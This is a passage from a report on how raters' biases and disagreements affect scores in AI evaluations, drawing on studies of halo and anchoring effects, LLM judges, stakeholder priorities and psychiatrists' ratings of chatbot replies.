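The same ratings can also get a different label depending on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76 on the same patients. On the 1977 scale, these are "moderate" and "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. But Einarsson and colleagues used the scale as a guide to their coefficients, and on it the reviewers' agreement on hallucinations would be "substantial".

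*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, points out that a low agreement coefficient may reflect careless raters, a vague construct or raters who see the matter differently. Discarding the ratings would make sense only if the raters were careless.

Checking whether the remaining disagreement could change the decision is more useful than labelling the level of agreement. The 2023 Transparency Index reports that its two raters initially disagreed on 148 of 1,000 scores, or about 15 per company. Meta finished with 54 points and Amazon with 12, so changing 15 scores for each company would not reverse their order. But OpenAI finished only one point ahead of Stability AI, and another pair of raters could easily have reversed that order.

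## Common biases in how raters use a scale

Raters can agree closely and still share a bias. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters largely agreed about staff, although their scores bunched at the generous end and showed halo effects. A coefficient of agreement would reveal neither problem, but each bias leaves a pattern in the individual scores:

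| Bias | What the rater does | Pattern in the scores | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Scores low or high across the board | The rater's average differs from other raters' averages on the same systems | Individual differences average out; a leniency that the whole group shares remains |
| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | Scores bunch in the middle | None if most raters do it |
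| Halo effect | Lets a general impression colour separate qualities | Each system gets similar scores on every quality | Personal impressions average out; a shared impression remains |
| Anchoring | Stays close to a number or claim seen beforehand | Scores lie nearer to it than those of raters who did not see it | None if everyone saw the same thing |
| Favouring one's own product or choice | Scores one system too high | The rater's score for that system stands out, while the others look normal | Outsiders dilute it; colleagues with the same interest do not |

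### Severity and central tendency

A severe rater is easy to find in a large group. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rated performances in simulations, classed raters as "hawks" if their average was at least two standard deviations below the group's, and as "doves" if it was at least that far above. This test cannot work on a small panel. In a group of four, no rater's average can be two standard deviations from the group's.

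The average score from a small panel also depends more on how severe its raters happen to be. If individual severity has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average severity of a panel has a standard deviation of 0.58 points with three raters and 0.32 with ten. This matters most when a different panel scores each system.

Adding more raters does not reduce central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Suppose every rater scores from 1 to 5 and reports a score halfway between the true score and 3. A system that deserves a 5 gets a 4, and one that deserves a 1 gets a 2. The systems stay in the same order, but a pass mark of 2 would let the worst one through. The online workers in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) tended to avoid 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. They gave more 3s and 4s when they scored all the criteria at once than when they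 scored each one separately.

Comparing raters with a reference score can exaggerate this bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But some essays were probably in the weakest fifth only because a human had marked them too low, and any second rater would tend to score those higher.

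Sunkavalli therefore repeated the check on four sets of English-language essays in which each essay had two human scores, using one score to sort the essays by quality and the other to measure the models' errors. The models still compressed the scale on two sets, but showed no compression on the third and the opposite pattern on the fourth.

### Anchoring and favouritism

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). In an evaluation, a colleague's score or last year's result might anchor a rater's score in the same way.

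Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight AI models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the instructions described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. One model's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, the largest drop, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the information did not reduce the drop in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tested it with numerical scores, but it improved accuracy in a separate experiment on sorting company data into categories. Some of the drop may come from the word "revision" rather than the earlier score.

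This is evidence of anchoring because the earlier scores were chosen at random. In ordinary use, a low first score and a low second score may both be correct. An organisation can run the same test by hiding the first score from half of its raters.

The previous item can also affect how a rater scores the next one. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* explains that a weak essay may make a rater too harsh on the one that follows, or too generous because the next essay looks good by comparison. If each rater scores the items in a different random order, adding raters does help, because no item always follows the weak one.

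A supplier usually makes the same claim to everyone, so the claim's effect does not average out across raters. The closest evidence comes from a study of literature, *The human-authorship halo* (2025), in which switching the labels that attributed passages to a human or an AI changed people's choices between the passages by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3 points. Software buyers may react more or less strongly to a claim about accuracy.

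A check for severity can miss raters who favour their own product. Suppose the makers of products A and B score both. A's maker gives A a 5 and B a 3, and B's maker does the reverse. Each rater's scores average 4, so neither looks lenient, and the two biases cancel out, so each product also averages 4. If a second person from A's company joins and also gives A a 5 and B a 3, A's average rises to 4.33 and B's falls to 3.67. The same can happen on a buyer's panel if several members helped to choose the current supplier. Organisations' self-serving answers to questionnaires are a related problem, but in that case the scorer often has no competing product to compare.

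### A bank's comparison of ten agent platforms

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his data on a judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence and physique correlated at 0.51, which is hard to explain unless a general opinion of each cadet influenced both.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* suggests that the same effect may have occurred in a global bank's comparison of ten platforms for building AI agents. With help from the bank's innovation laboratory, the platforms' suppliers prepared and gave live demonstrations of three workloads: analysing the risk that a trading partner will not pay, answering questions from retrieved documents, and automating business processes.

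The bank's mixed panel of technical and business staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions: reflection (whether an agent finds and corrects its own errors), tool use, memory, planning, coordination between agents, ease of use, support for open protocols, measured performance, and evaluation and explainability. The totals fell into three tiers:

| Tier | Platforms | Total out of 90 |
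|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2O.ai, Google, Microsoft, Writer, Letta | 61.7–69.2 |
| 2 | Glean, CrewAI, UiPath | 41.4–43.0 |
| 3 | Portia AI, Squid AI | 32.0–37.0 |

The researchers recalculated the totals with two other sets of weights. One doubled the weight of evaluation and explainability, and the other doubled the weight of ease of use. Each also made smaller changes to the weights of two other dimensions. Every platform stayed in its tier, although Writer overtook Microsoft when ease of use counted double.

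To find out how closely the dimensions moved together, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha. It can measure the consistency of several raters, but here the dimensions take the raters' place:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the dimensions' variances / variance of the totals),

where *k* is the number of dimensions. If the dimensions were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the dimensions' variances, and alpha would be 0. If they moved in perfect step, with equal variances, alpha would be 1. In the bank's results, the dimensions' variances add up to 26.0 and the totals have a variance of 198.5, so

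alpha = 9/8 × (1 − 26.0/198.5) = 0.98.

Eight of the nine dimensions also had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, and the ninth, ease of use, had one of 0.66. Some correlation is expected because each dimension is part of the total, but nine unrelated dimensions with equal variances would correlate with it at only about 0.33. A high alpha is welcome when raters are supposed to measure the same thing, but the researchers read it as a sign of halo here because the dimensions were as different as memory and protocol support. They concluded that the panel had measured about one and a half constructs instead of nine.

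The high alpha also weakens the evidence from reweighting. If a platform's nine scores are nearly the same, its total will hardly change whatever weights the bank chooses. The tiers would therefore hold up under reweighting whether they reflected real quality or the polish of the demonstrations. The tiers also matched the panel's consensus in discussion, but the same people produced both.

The bank did not keep individual scores, so nobody can measure agreement between raters or check for severe ones. The averages suggest that panels ranged from about three to ten people. A severe panel would lower all nine of a platform's scores and so raise alpha even without a halo effect. But severity would explain the whole gap between the top two tiers only if the panels differed by about 2 points on every dimension.

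### Halo or good platforms?

A platform may score well on several qualities because it is good at most things. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call real overlap between qualities "true halo" and overlap that comes from raters' judgement "illusory halo". Both kinds of overlap raise alpha.

AI models' results on standard tests show how much real overlap is possible. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had taken the same 12 tests, which covered areas such as academic knowledge, programming and professional work. No panel watched a demonstration, yet the average rank correlation between tests was 0.79. For *k* measures with equal variances and an average correlation *r*,

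alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine tests with an average correlation of 0.79 would have an alpha of 0.97. The bank's alpha of 0.98 corresponds to an only slightly higher average correlation, about 0.83. Alpha also rises with the number of dimensions, so nine dimensions with an average correlation of just 0.50 would have an alpha of 0.90.

The comparison has limits. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and Zhu found that release dates accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, also warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. The bank, however, compared products on offer at the same time. A platform's memory and protocol support depend on its engineers' choices as well as the underlying model, so there is less reason to expect them to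 rise together. Zhu's result shows that an alpha of 0.98 can't establish halo by itself, but the bank's panel may still have been affected by it.

The bank's own scores contain some evidence that raters distinguished between the dimensions. Microsoft was in the top tier but received only 5.00 for ease of use, less than UiPath's 6.40. Letta, which grew out of research on memory for AI agents, had the highest memory score, which could reflect either the product or its reputation among raters.

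The published averages also give an alpha of only about 0.7 among the top five platforms and 0.8 among the other five, so most of the 0.98 comes from the gap between strong and weak platforms. The lower values do not rule out a halo effect, because five demonstrations of similar quality would leave similar overall impressions. Five platforms are also too few for a stable estimate.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to have some raters score every dimension and others score only one. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) did this with 2,000 school essays in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*. Four groups of raters each scored a single quality, such as organisation or voice, while another group scored all four. The average correlation between qualities was 0.54 when different raters scored them and 0.67 when the same raters scored all four. Most of the correlation remained without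 a shared rater, but halo probably added to it. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to the groups at random, which weakens the evidence.

Individual raters' scores would also help. If raters who scored a platform above the panel average for memory also tended to score it above average for protocol support, a personal impression of the platform would be a likely cause. This test would miss an impression that the whole panel shared. To detect that, the bank could measure some dimensions directly, such as by checking whether an agent still remembers an instruction a week later, and compare the results with the panel's scores.

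Platforms with uneven strengths are especially useful for detecting halo. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) compares how accurately AI models score two groups of texts: those that are equally good in every respect, and those that are good in some respects and bad in others. Halo barely reduces accuracy for the first group, because the general impression is right for every quality, but it makes scores for the second group less accurate. The bank could show its panel an otherwise excellent platform with the memory switched off. If the memory score stayed high, the raters would be scoring something other than memory.

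Without such data, the size of the correlations is weak evidence for or against a halo effect. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences in the actual correlations reliably changed the correlations between the ratings.

### Evidence for each dimension and separate scoring

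The bank study proposes that suppliers provide evidence for each dimension, such as logs of an agent's actions, results from its evaluation tools and a copy of its memory. A rater who scores memory from that copy has less reason to rely on how well the presenter spoke. But the bank's performance scores relied on the suppliers' own figures, which makes anchoring more likely. The study also recommends that buyers run the tests themselves.

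It also proposes scoring the dimensions in separate sessions or giving them to specialist sub-panels. A session on memory would cover all ten platforms before the panel turned to planning. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a paper on university admissions, cites research in which this order reduced halo compared with finishing one application before starting the next. Sunkavalli found a similar benefit when six AI models scored each quality of an essay in a separate request. Median halo, adjusted for the essays' overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

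Separate sub-panels may still see the same polished demonstration. Lai and colleagues found signs of a common influence even when each rater scored only one quality, perhaps because each had read the whole essay. Sub-panels work better if each sees only the evidence for its own dimension. Using sub-panels also makes it harder to compare dimensions, because a platform's low score for planning may mean only that the planning experts scored harshly. Comparisons between platforms remain fair as long as each sub-panel scores every platform.

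### AI models as raters

AI models can score thousands of answers cheaply, but they differ in severity, as people do. In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. Yet all 12 models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a model by its correlation would not learn how severe it was. In one case, updating a model to a newer version lowered its scores by 133 points. Having a model score the same essay repeatedly made its average score steadier but did not remove its bias.

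Two models can also apply the same rubric differently. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, had two models score 5,760 AI-written answers about transport from 0 to 4 on eight qualities. They chose scoring models from companies whose models weren't being tested, so that neither would favour its own family. Agreement between the two (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.42 for caution but −0.35 for technical detail and −0.11 for mentions of cost.

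Rafe and Das conclude that the models applied different thresholds to those two qualities. For example, one might give a 3 for any technical term while the other required figures. A large constant gap between two raters can make alpha negative, but so can opposite rankings. The models' average scores and the correlation between the two sets of scores would show which was the cause.

Models can agree well with each other even when the scale is faulty. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models to rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the five answers did not work as an ordered scale because the threshold for a higher answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for the answer below it.

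Adding more models may do little to reduce a bias they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI models agreed more with each other than with human labels on all seven sets of graded ratings, and 31 of 35 average errors were in the same direction. Mistakes in the human labels could also produce this pattern, so evaluators should check against a second set of human ratings before deciding to correct the models.

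## Why developers, users and domain experts give different scores

Severity, anchoring and halo effects can distort any rater's scores. Other differences come from the raters' roles. A developer may have read the test reports, a user knows how the product behaves in everyday use, and a domain expert knows the consequences of a mistake. They may also interpret the questions differently, have different priorities and have different interests in the result. The assessments of the Norwegian marketplace's product recommender show how much such scores can differ.

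### Four assessments of one product recommender

The recommender chooses products for each shopper using data such as browsing, past purchases and demographics. Tokas and two colleagues at the Norwegian institute SINTEF wanted to find out whether ALTAI works for a component that a company bought rather than built.

The three specialise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They went through the framework together, and then each tried out the questions on human agency and oversight and noted anything ambiguous. After discussing their notes, each completed the whole questionnaire alone. For the marketplace, a senior manager and a senior technical employee completed one questionnaire together. These were some of the approximate scores:

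| Requirement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1–1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middling | 3 | 3.5–4 | 1–1.5 |
| Accountability | Low to middling | 3 | 3 | 1–1.5 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Low | 1.5 | Low | 1–1.5 |

The company gave itself high scores on only two of the seven requirements, about 4 each for transparency and privacy. It gave itself 1 to 1.5 on the other five, for an average of about 2. The second researcher's average was about 2.8, so at least one outsider was more generous overall than the company.

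The pattern may reflect what the company knew. A business that buys its recommender still handles its customers' data and decides what to tell them, but it depends on the supplier to tell it how well the system resists attacks. The two high scores could still be inflated, since shoppers are more likely to ask about privacy than about robustness. But the company had little to gain from a flattering result, because the researchers did not name it.

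The gap between the researchers is more surprising. They had the same information and no product to sell, yet one gave transparency 0 and the other two gave it about 3. Their pilot had covered only one of the seven requirements, which was not transparency, and the online questionnaire has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess. A rater who has seen no evidence of transparency might give 0, while another might assume that an ordinary commercial product is reasonably transparent and give 3. Neither score shows how little the rater knew. Tokas and colleagues want the tool to record how confident respondents are in each answer.

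Technical robustness scored low in all four assessments, but this is weak evidence that the recommender is fragile. The raters may have agreed only because they all lacked the same evidence. The researchers had seen no security tests or performance results, and the company's senior staff could not answer several questions about how the component works internally.

The researchers chose not to ask the supplier for its documents because companies that buy AI often have to manage without them. This made the exercise realistic, but nobody knows how much closer the scores would have been with full documentation. The study also covers only one case, and the three outside raters had designed it. The company found the assessment of very little use for judging the recommender, since many questions seemed meant for businesses that develop their own AI. Tokas and colleagues recommend using ALTAI's charts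 to start a discussion, not to measure trustworthiness.

### Four causes of disagreement and how to test for them

Tokas and colleagues attributed the variation to differences in raters' information, understanding of the questions and values, but could not separate these causes. Another possible cause is a rater's stake in the result, which matters more when a sale or a licence depends on the score. An organisation that knows the cause can choose a suitable remedy, since giving raters more documents, for example, will not settle a disagreement about values.

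Differences in information are the easiest to test for. The organiser gives every rater the same documents and asks them to score again without seeing anyone else's scores, which could influence their own. If the scores move closer together, differences in what raters knew caused at least part of the gap.

Raters with the same information may still interpret a question differently. For *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 users of language models, the programs behind chatbots, and surveyed 379 people. The users understood safety and security mainly as data protection. On transparency, survey respondents preferred information about how a company handles their data to information about the system itself in 81% of comparisons. An engineer asked about transparency might first consider whether anyone can trace how the model reached an answer.

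To test whether scores differ because raters interpret a question differently, the organiser can ask them to write down what they took it to mean. The organiser can then replace "Is the system transparent?" with a narrower question, such as "Does the company tell users how long it keeps their data?" If the scores converge, the raters had mostly disagreed about what "transparent" meant.

People who agree on the facts and the question can still disagree about what is good enough. To test for this, assessors can ask raters to estimate how often a system makes a certain mistake, and then to say how often would be acceptable. If raters agree on the estimate but not on the acceptable rate, the cause is probably their values. Tokas and colleagues expect values to matter more for some requirements than for others. With enough documentation, raters could check most claims about technical robustness,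 but they could know everything about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair.

A stake in the result is the hardest cause of different scores to isolate, because people with a stake usually have special knowledge too. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public on whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Only 4% of the public were in favour, compared with 31% of practitioners, though most practitioners were also against it.

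Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since practitioners' pay and careers may benefit from faster development, while other people may fear for their jobs. The difference may also come from information, since practitioners may know better how much work it takes to find and contact every copyright holder. The survey cannot separate these two explanations. Its participants came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, so its percentages may not hold for practitioners or the public in general.

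To test whether raters' stake in the result affects their scores, the organiser can have them score the same evidence under the name of a company they have no connection with. Alternatively, the organiser can tell a random half of the raters that their scores will stay confidential and the other half that a customer will see them.

An organisation could combine these tests, as in this invented example. A hospital asks ten nurses and ten of a supplier's developers to assess a program that warns staff when a patient is getting worse. They score its safety from 1 to 5.

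| What the raters have in front of them | Developers' average | Nurses' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own knowledge | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| The same test results and incident reports | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same evidence, with "safe" defined as missing few patients | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| The same evidence and definition, under an unrelated company's name | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Sharing the evidence closes 1.0 of the 2.6 points, the definition 0.5, and the change of name 0.4. The remaining 0.7 probably reflects values, such as how many missed patients each group would accept. These amounts are rough, because they could change if the hospital ran the steps in another order, and the developers might recognise their own program despite the new name. Some people also change their scores without any new information, so a few raters should score the program twice with nothing changed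 in between, for comparison.

### What practitioners and the public value

Suppose two raters agree that a system deserves 5 for fairness and 2 for safety. If one gives fairness three-quarters of the weight and safety one-quarter, that rater's overall score is 4.25. If the other reverses those weights, the overall score is 2.75. The 1.5-point gap comes entirely from how they weight the two criteria.

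*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) is an early survey of such priorities. It compared AI practitioners in the United States with a representative sample of the public and with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI. It had answers from 140 practitioners, 516 members of the public and 607 crowdworkers, not counting people who failed attention checks.

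Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. They then rated seven values for imaginary systems that diagnosed disease, screened loan applications, matched advertisements to viewers or recommended films. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, such as privacy and performance.

Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also tended to rate the values as less important for the imaginary systems. The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's. When values conflicted, the groups often agreed. All three put safety ahead of personal autonomy, and privacy ahead of performance. They disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance, with the public split almost evenly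 and practitioners leaning towards fairness.

Part of the difference comes from who works in AI. In this sample, 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important, and there were fewer of both among the practitioners, which explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness over performance.

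Differences between groups were small compared with those between individuals. After adjusting for demographics and experience, practitioners rated five of the seven values lower than the public did, by 0.06 to 0.10 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half a step on a five-point scale. The type of system, the person's group and all the personal characteristics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. An organisation therefore can't predict an individual developer's or user's priorities from their role, and a panel with one member from each group may represent none of the groups well.

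The survey is also several years old, and most of the practitioners volunteered through Twitter. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, notes that such a survey reveals little about why people prioritize one value over another. Priorities also vary within a role. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, cites a study in which Chinese practitioners were optimistic that AI could reduce income gaps between regions, while others worried about racial and gender inequality.

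More recent evidence on users comes from Benk and colleagues, whose survey respondents rated the importance of 13 standards for language models from 1 to 100. Privacy (87), safety (87) and security (86) rated highest. Accountability, fairness and performance followed at 76 to 77, and sustainability came last at 61. The order resembles the public's in the earlier survey, except that performance ranked lower this time. Benk and colleagues did not survey developers, so their results can't show a gap between developers and users.

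The interviews suggest that users' priorities can change quickly. Before the interview, one participant would have named explainability and privacy as the most relevant standards, but after discussing the standards, they named accountability. Another knew little about what an audit involved or who would carry it out. A user might therefore give audits a low importance score only because they had never heard of them.

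### Can AI models stand in for stakeholders?

Recruiting people from every group takes time and money, so some researchers have AI models play the roles instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of other programs' predictions. One explanation showed which changes to a customer's details would alter a prediction about whether the customer would leave a phone company. GPT-5.4 gave all the scores, rating the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities in the roles of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user.

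The simulated end user generally gave the lowest scores. Its scores were 1.84 points lower than the simulated developer's for simplicity, 1.51 lower for how understandable the explanation was overall, and 1.05 lower for how much it helped with a decision. For transparency, they were only about 0.3 points lower than the other three roles' scores.

These gaps are plausible, but the instructions almost guaranteed them by describing the model as an end user with "no technical background" who just wanted a "clear, simple explanation". A model can fit that description by giving anything technical a lower score, whether or not real customers would find it confusing.

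Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also had 48 people rate some of the explanations. For four text explanations, they compared people's average scores on the eight qualities with the model's. The rank correlation across the 32 pairs of scores was 0.69. This comparison does not test the simulated roles, because the researchers averaged the model's scores over all four roles and did not sort the people by role.

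The correlation may also be high partly because people and the model both gave the explanations higher scores for clarity than for usefulness, which they could do without agreeing on which explanation was best. The model ranked the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to people for how much they helped with a decision (a correlation of −0.89), although four explanations are too few for a firm conclusion.

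The gaps between roles may also depend on the model. Role accounted for about 63% of the variation in GPT-5.4's scores for how understandable the explanations were. When the researchers repeated the test, scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.67, but scores from Mistral Small 4 correlated at only 0.18. That second correlation should have been much higher if Mistral Small 4 had marked explanations down as sharply as GPT-5.4 did in the end-user role.

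AI models can also answer more like one group than another when nobody assigns them a role. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave AI models the questions from the 2022 survey and focused on the eight models that answered most consistently. Those models and the practitioners most often chose the same five values: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. Across all 12 values, the models' choices correlated at 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' but only 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's.

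The pattern was weaker in the other tasks. When the models rated values for particular systems, three of the eight came closer to the public than to practitioners. When they chose between conflicting values, they matched both groups about equally well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may give different results, but an organisation that uses a model to represent the public could get developers' priorities again instead.

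Ma and colleagues recommend checking that simulated ratings match those of real users before relying on them. That would mean asking, say, 30 real developers and 30 real customers to score the same explanations, then comparing the gap between their scores with the simulated gap. Even without this check, simulated users can help find confusing questions in a draft questionnaire, because real users will then test the corrected version.

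### Who can answer which questions

Benk and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics to sort standards by how easily users can check them. Users can check some standards before they start by reading a document, for example to see whether the company's policy promises anonymity. They can judge others by using the system. They can't verify the rest even after long use. For example, a chatbot user sees only the answers the chatbot gives them, so they can't tell whether it serves other people equally well.

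The other groups have blind spots too:

| Group | Well placed to judge | Poorly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data, test results and known faults | How people use the system in practice |
| Deployers | Staff training, complaints, and how often staff overrule the system | The inner workings of a system they bought |
| Users | Whether results are clear and help with the task | Security, and fairness to other people |
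| Domain experts | Whether an answer is correct, and how serious an error would be | Whether a layperson would understand the answer |
| Affected people who are not users | What a decision did to them, and whether they could challenge it | How the system works, and how it treated others |

Everyone answers the same questions in ALTAI. Separate questionnaires for each role, like those of Kioskli and colleagues, and a "don't know" option would both reduce guessing. Comparing two groups' scores is most useful on questions both can answer. Even then, members of the same profession may disagree, and the organisation still has to decide how much each group's view should count.

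Many evaluations leave out some of these groups. Ma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers on systems for interacting with language models. Of the 13 papers from language-technology conferences that included tests with people, only three recruited domain experts. The others used crowdworkers or students, or did not describe participants' backgrounds. Only five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants. They also describe a tutoring system that teachers evaluated, although its intended users were students. Parents could also have contributed.

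People who are affected by a system's decisions but never use it are especially easy to overlook. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) calls them decision subjects. When a doctor uses AI to choose a treatment, the doctor is the user and the patient is the decision subject. The researchers interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven decision subjects, most of whom had applied for jobs where AI helped select candidates.

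Several practitioners thought it important to be open about how their team had prepared the data and built the system, but none of the decision subjects mentioned this in connection with trust. Practitioners valued interactive systems because users could explore the results and ask for more explanation, whereas decision subjects wanted interaction so that they could contest a decision. One wished to "negotiate" with the system, and another felt "filtered out". A developer could therefore give a system full marks for interactivity because recruiters can adjust its settings, while a rejected applicant would give it none.

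Fourteen interviews can show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. The decision subjects had not dealt with the systems these practitioners built, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the systems. Four of the seven decision subjects were engineers or software developers, and people with less technical knowledge might have raised other problems. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, only 43% of the papers on practitioners reported participants' gender and race, and many of those acknowledged having too many white, Western and male participants compared with the people AI systems affect.

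No shopper, seller or supplier took part in the Norwegian assessments, although Tokas and colleagues recommend including developers and representatives of users where possible. Sellers may have the most to lose, because recommenders can favour products that are already popular. A seller whose goods rarely appear may not realise this and may conclude that nobody wants them. The marketplace could ask sellers how long their goods took to sell and compare the answers with its records of how often the recommender showed each item.

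## Whether disagreement among experts is error

Developers and users can disagree because they know and want different things. Experts in one profession have much more in common, so evaluators usually treat differences between their scores as error and average the scores. AI companies do much the same when they train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Whether it is right to treat disagreement as error depends on what the experts disagree about.

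### The argument for averaging

The usual argument assumes that every item has one right score, which each expert estimates with some error. If experts are as likely to score too high as too low, and their errors are unrelated to one another, the errors tend to cancel out. The mean of many experts' scores then approaches the right score.

To show where this can fail, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write each rating as a sum:

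rating = right score + difficulty of the item + tendency of the rater + momentary noise.

Averaging many raters' scores cancels out momentary noise, such as the effect of tiredness, but not a tendency that all the raters share. It also does not remove the effect of a difficult item, such as a blurred image, because the difficulty affects every rater in the same way.

Experts' errors may also be correlated, since people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors correlate at 0.3, averaging three experts' scores reduces the standard deviation to about 0.73 points. Adding another 97 experts of the same kind reduces it only to 0.55, compared with 0.10 if all 100 experts' errors were independent.

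The most doubtful premise is that there is one right score. For tasks such as judging hate speech, Chew and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which each rater has their own right score, and they offer a test of which version fits a set of ratings better. In the second version, the mean is an average opinion, as in a poll, which can be worth knowing but depends on whom the evaluator asked.

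### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and heavy drinking. Four AI models wrote 90 replies each. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples. Each then scored every reply alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

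| Factor | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
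| Likelihood of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |

All eight ICCs are below 0.40, which the researchers consider poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56. Psychiatrist A's overall mean was 0.55 points higher than C's. For boundaries, which covers whether a reply is clear about the AI's limits and the need for professional help, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning agreement was worse than chance.

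Disagreement was high where a bad reply could be fatal. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The researchers call suicide and self-harm the most contested categories, but their figure for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.

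The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. C emphasised cultural context and wanted the AI to state its limits. The researchers concluded that the psychiatrists hold different but legitimate clinical philosophies, that better measurement would not remove the disagreement, and that averaging hides it.

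### Philosophy, scale use or rubric?

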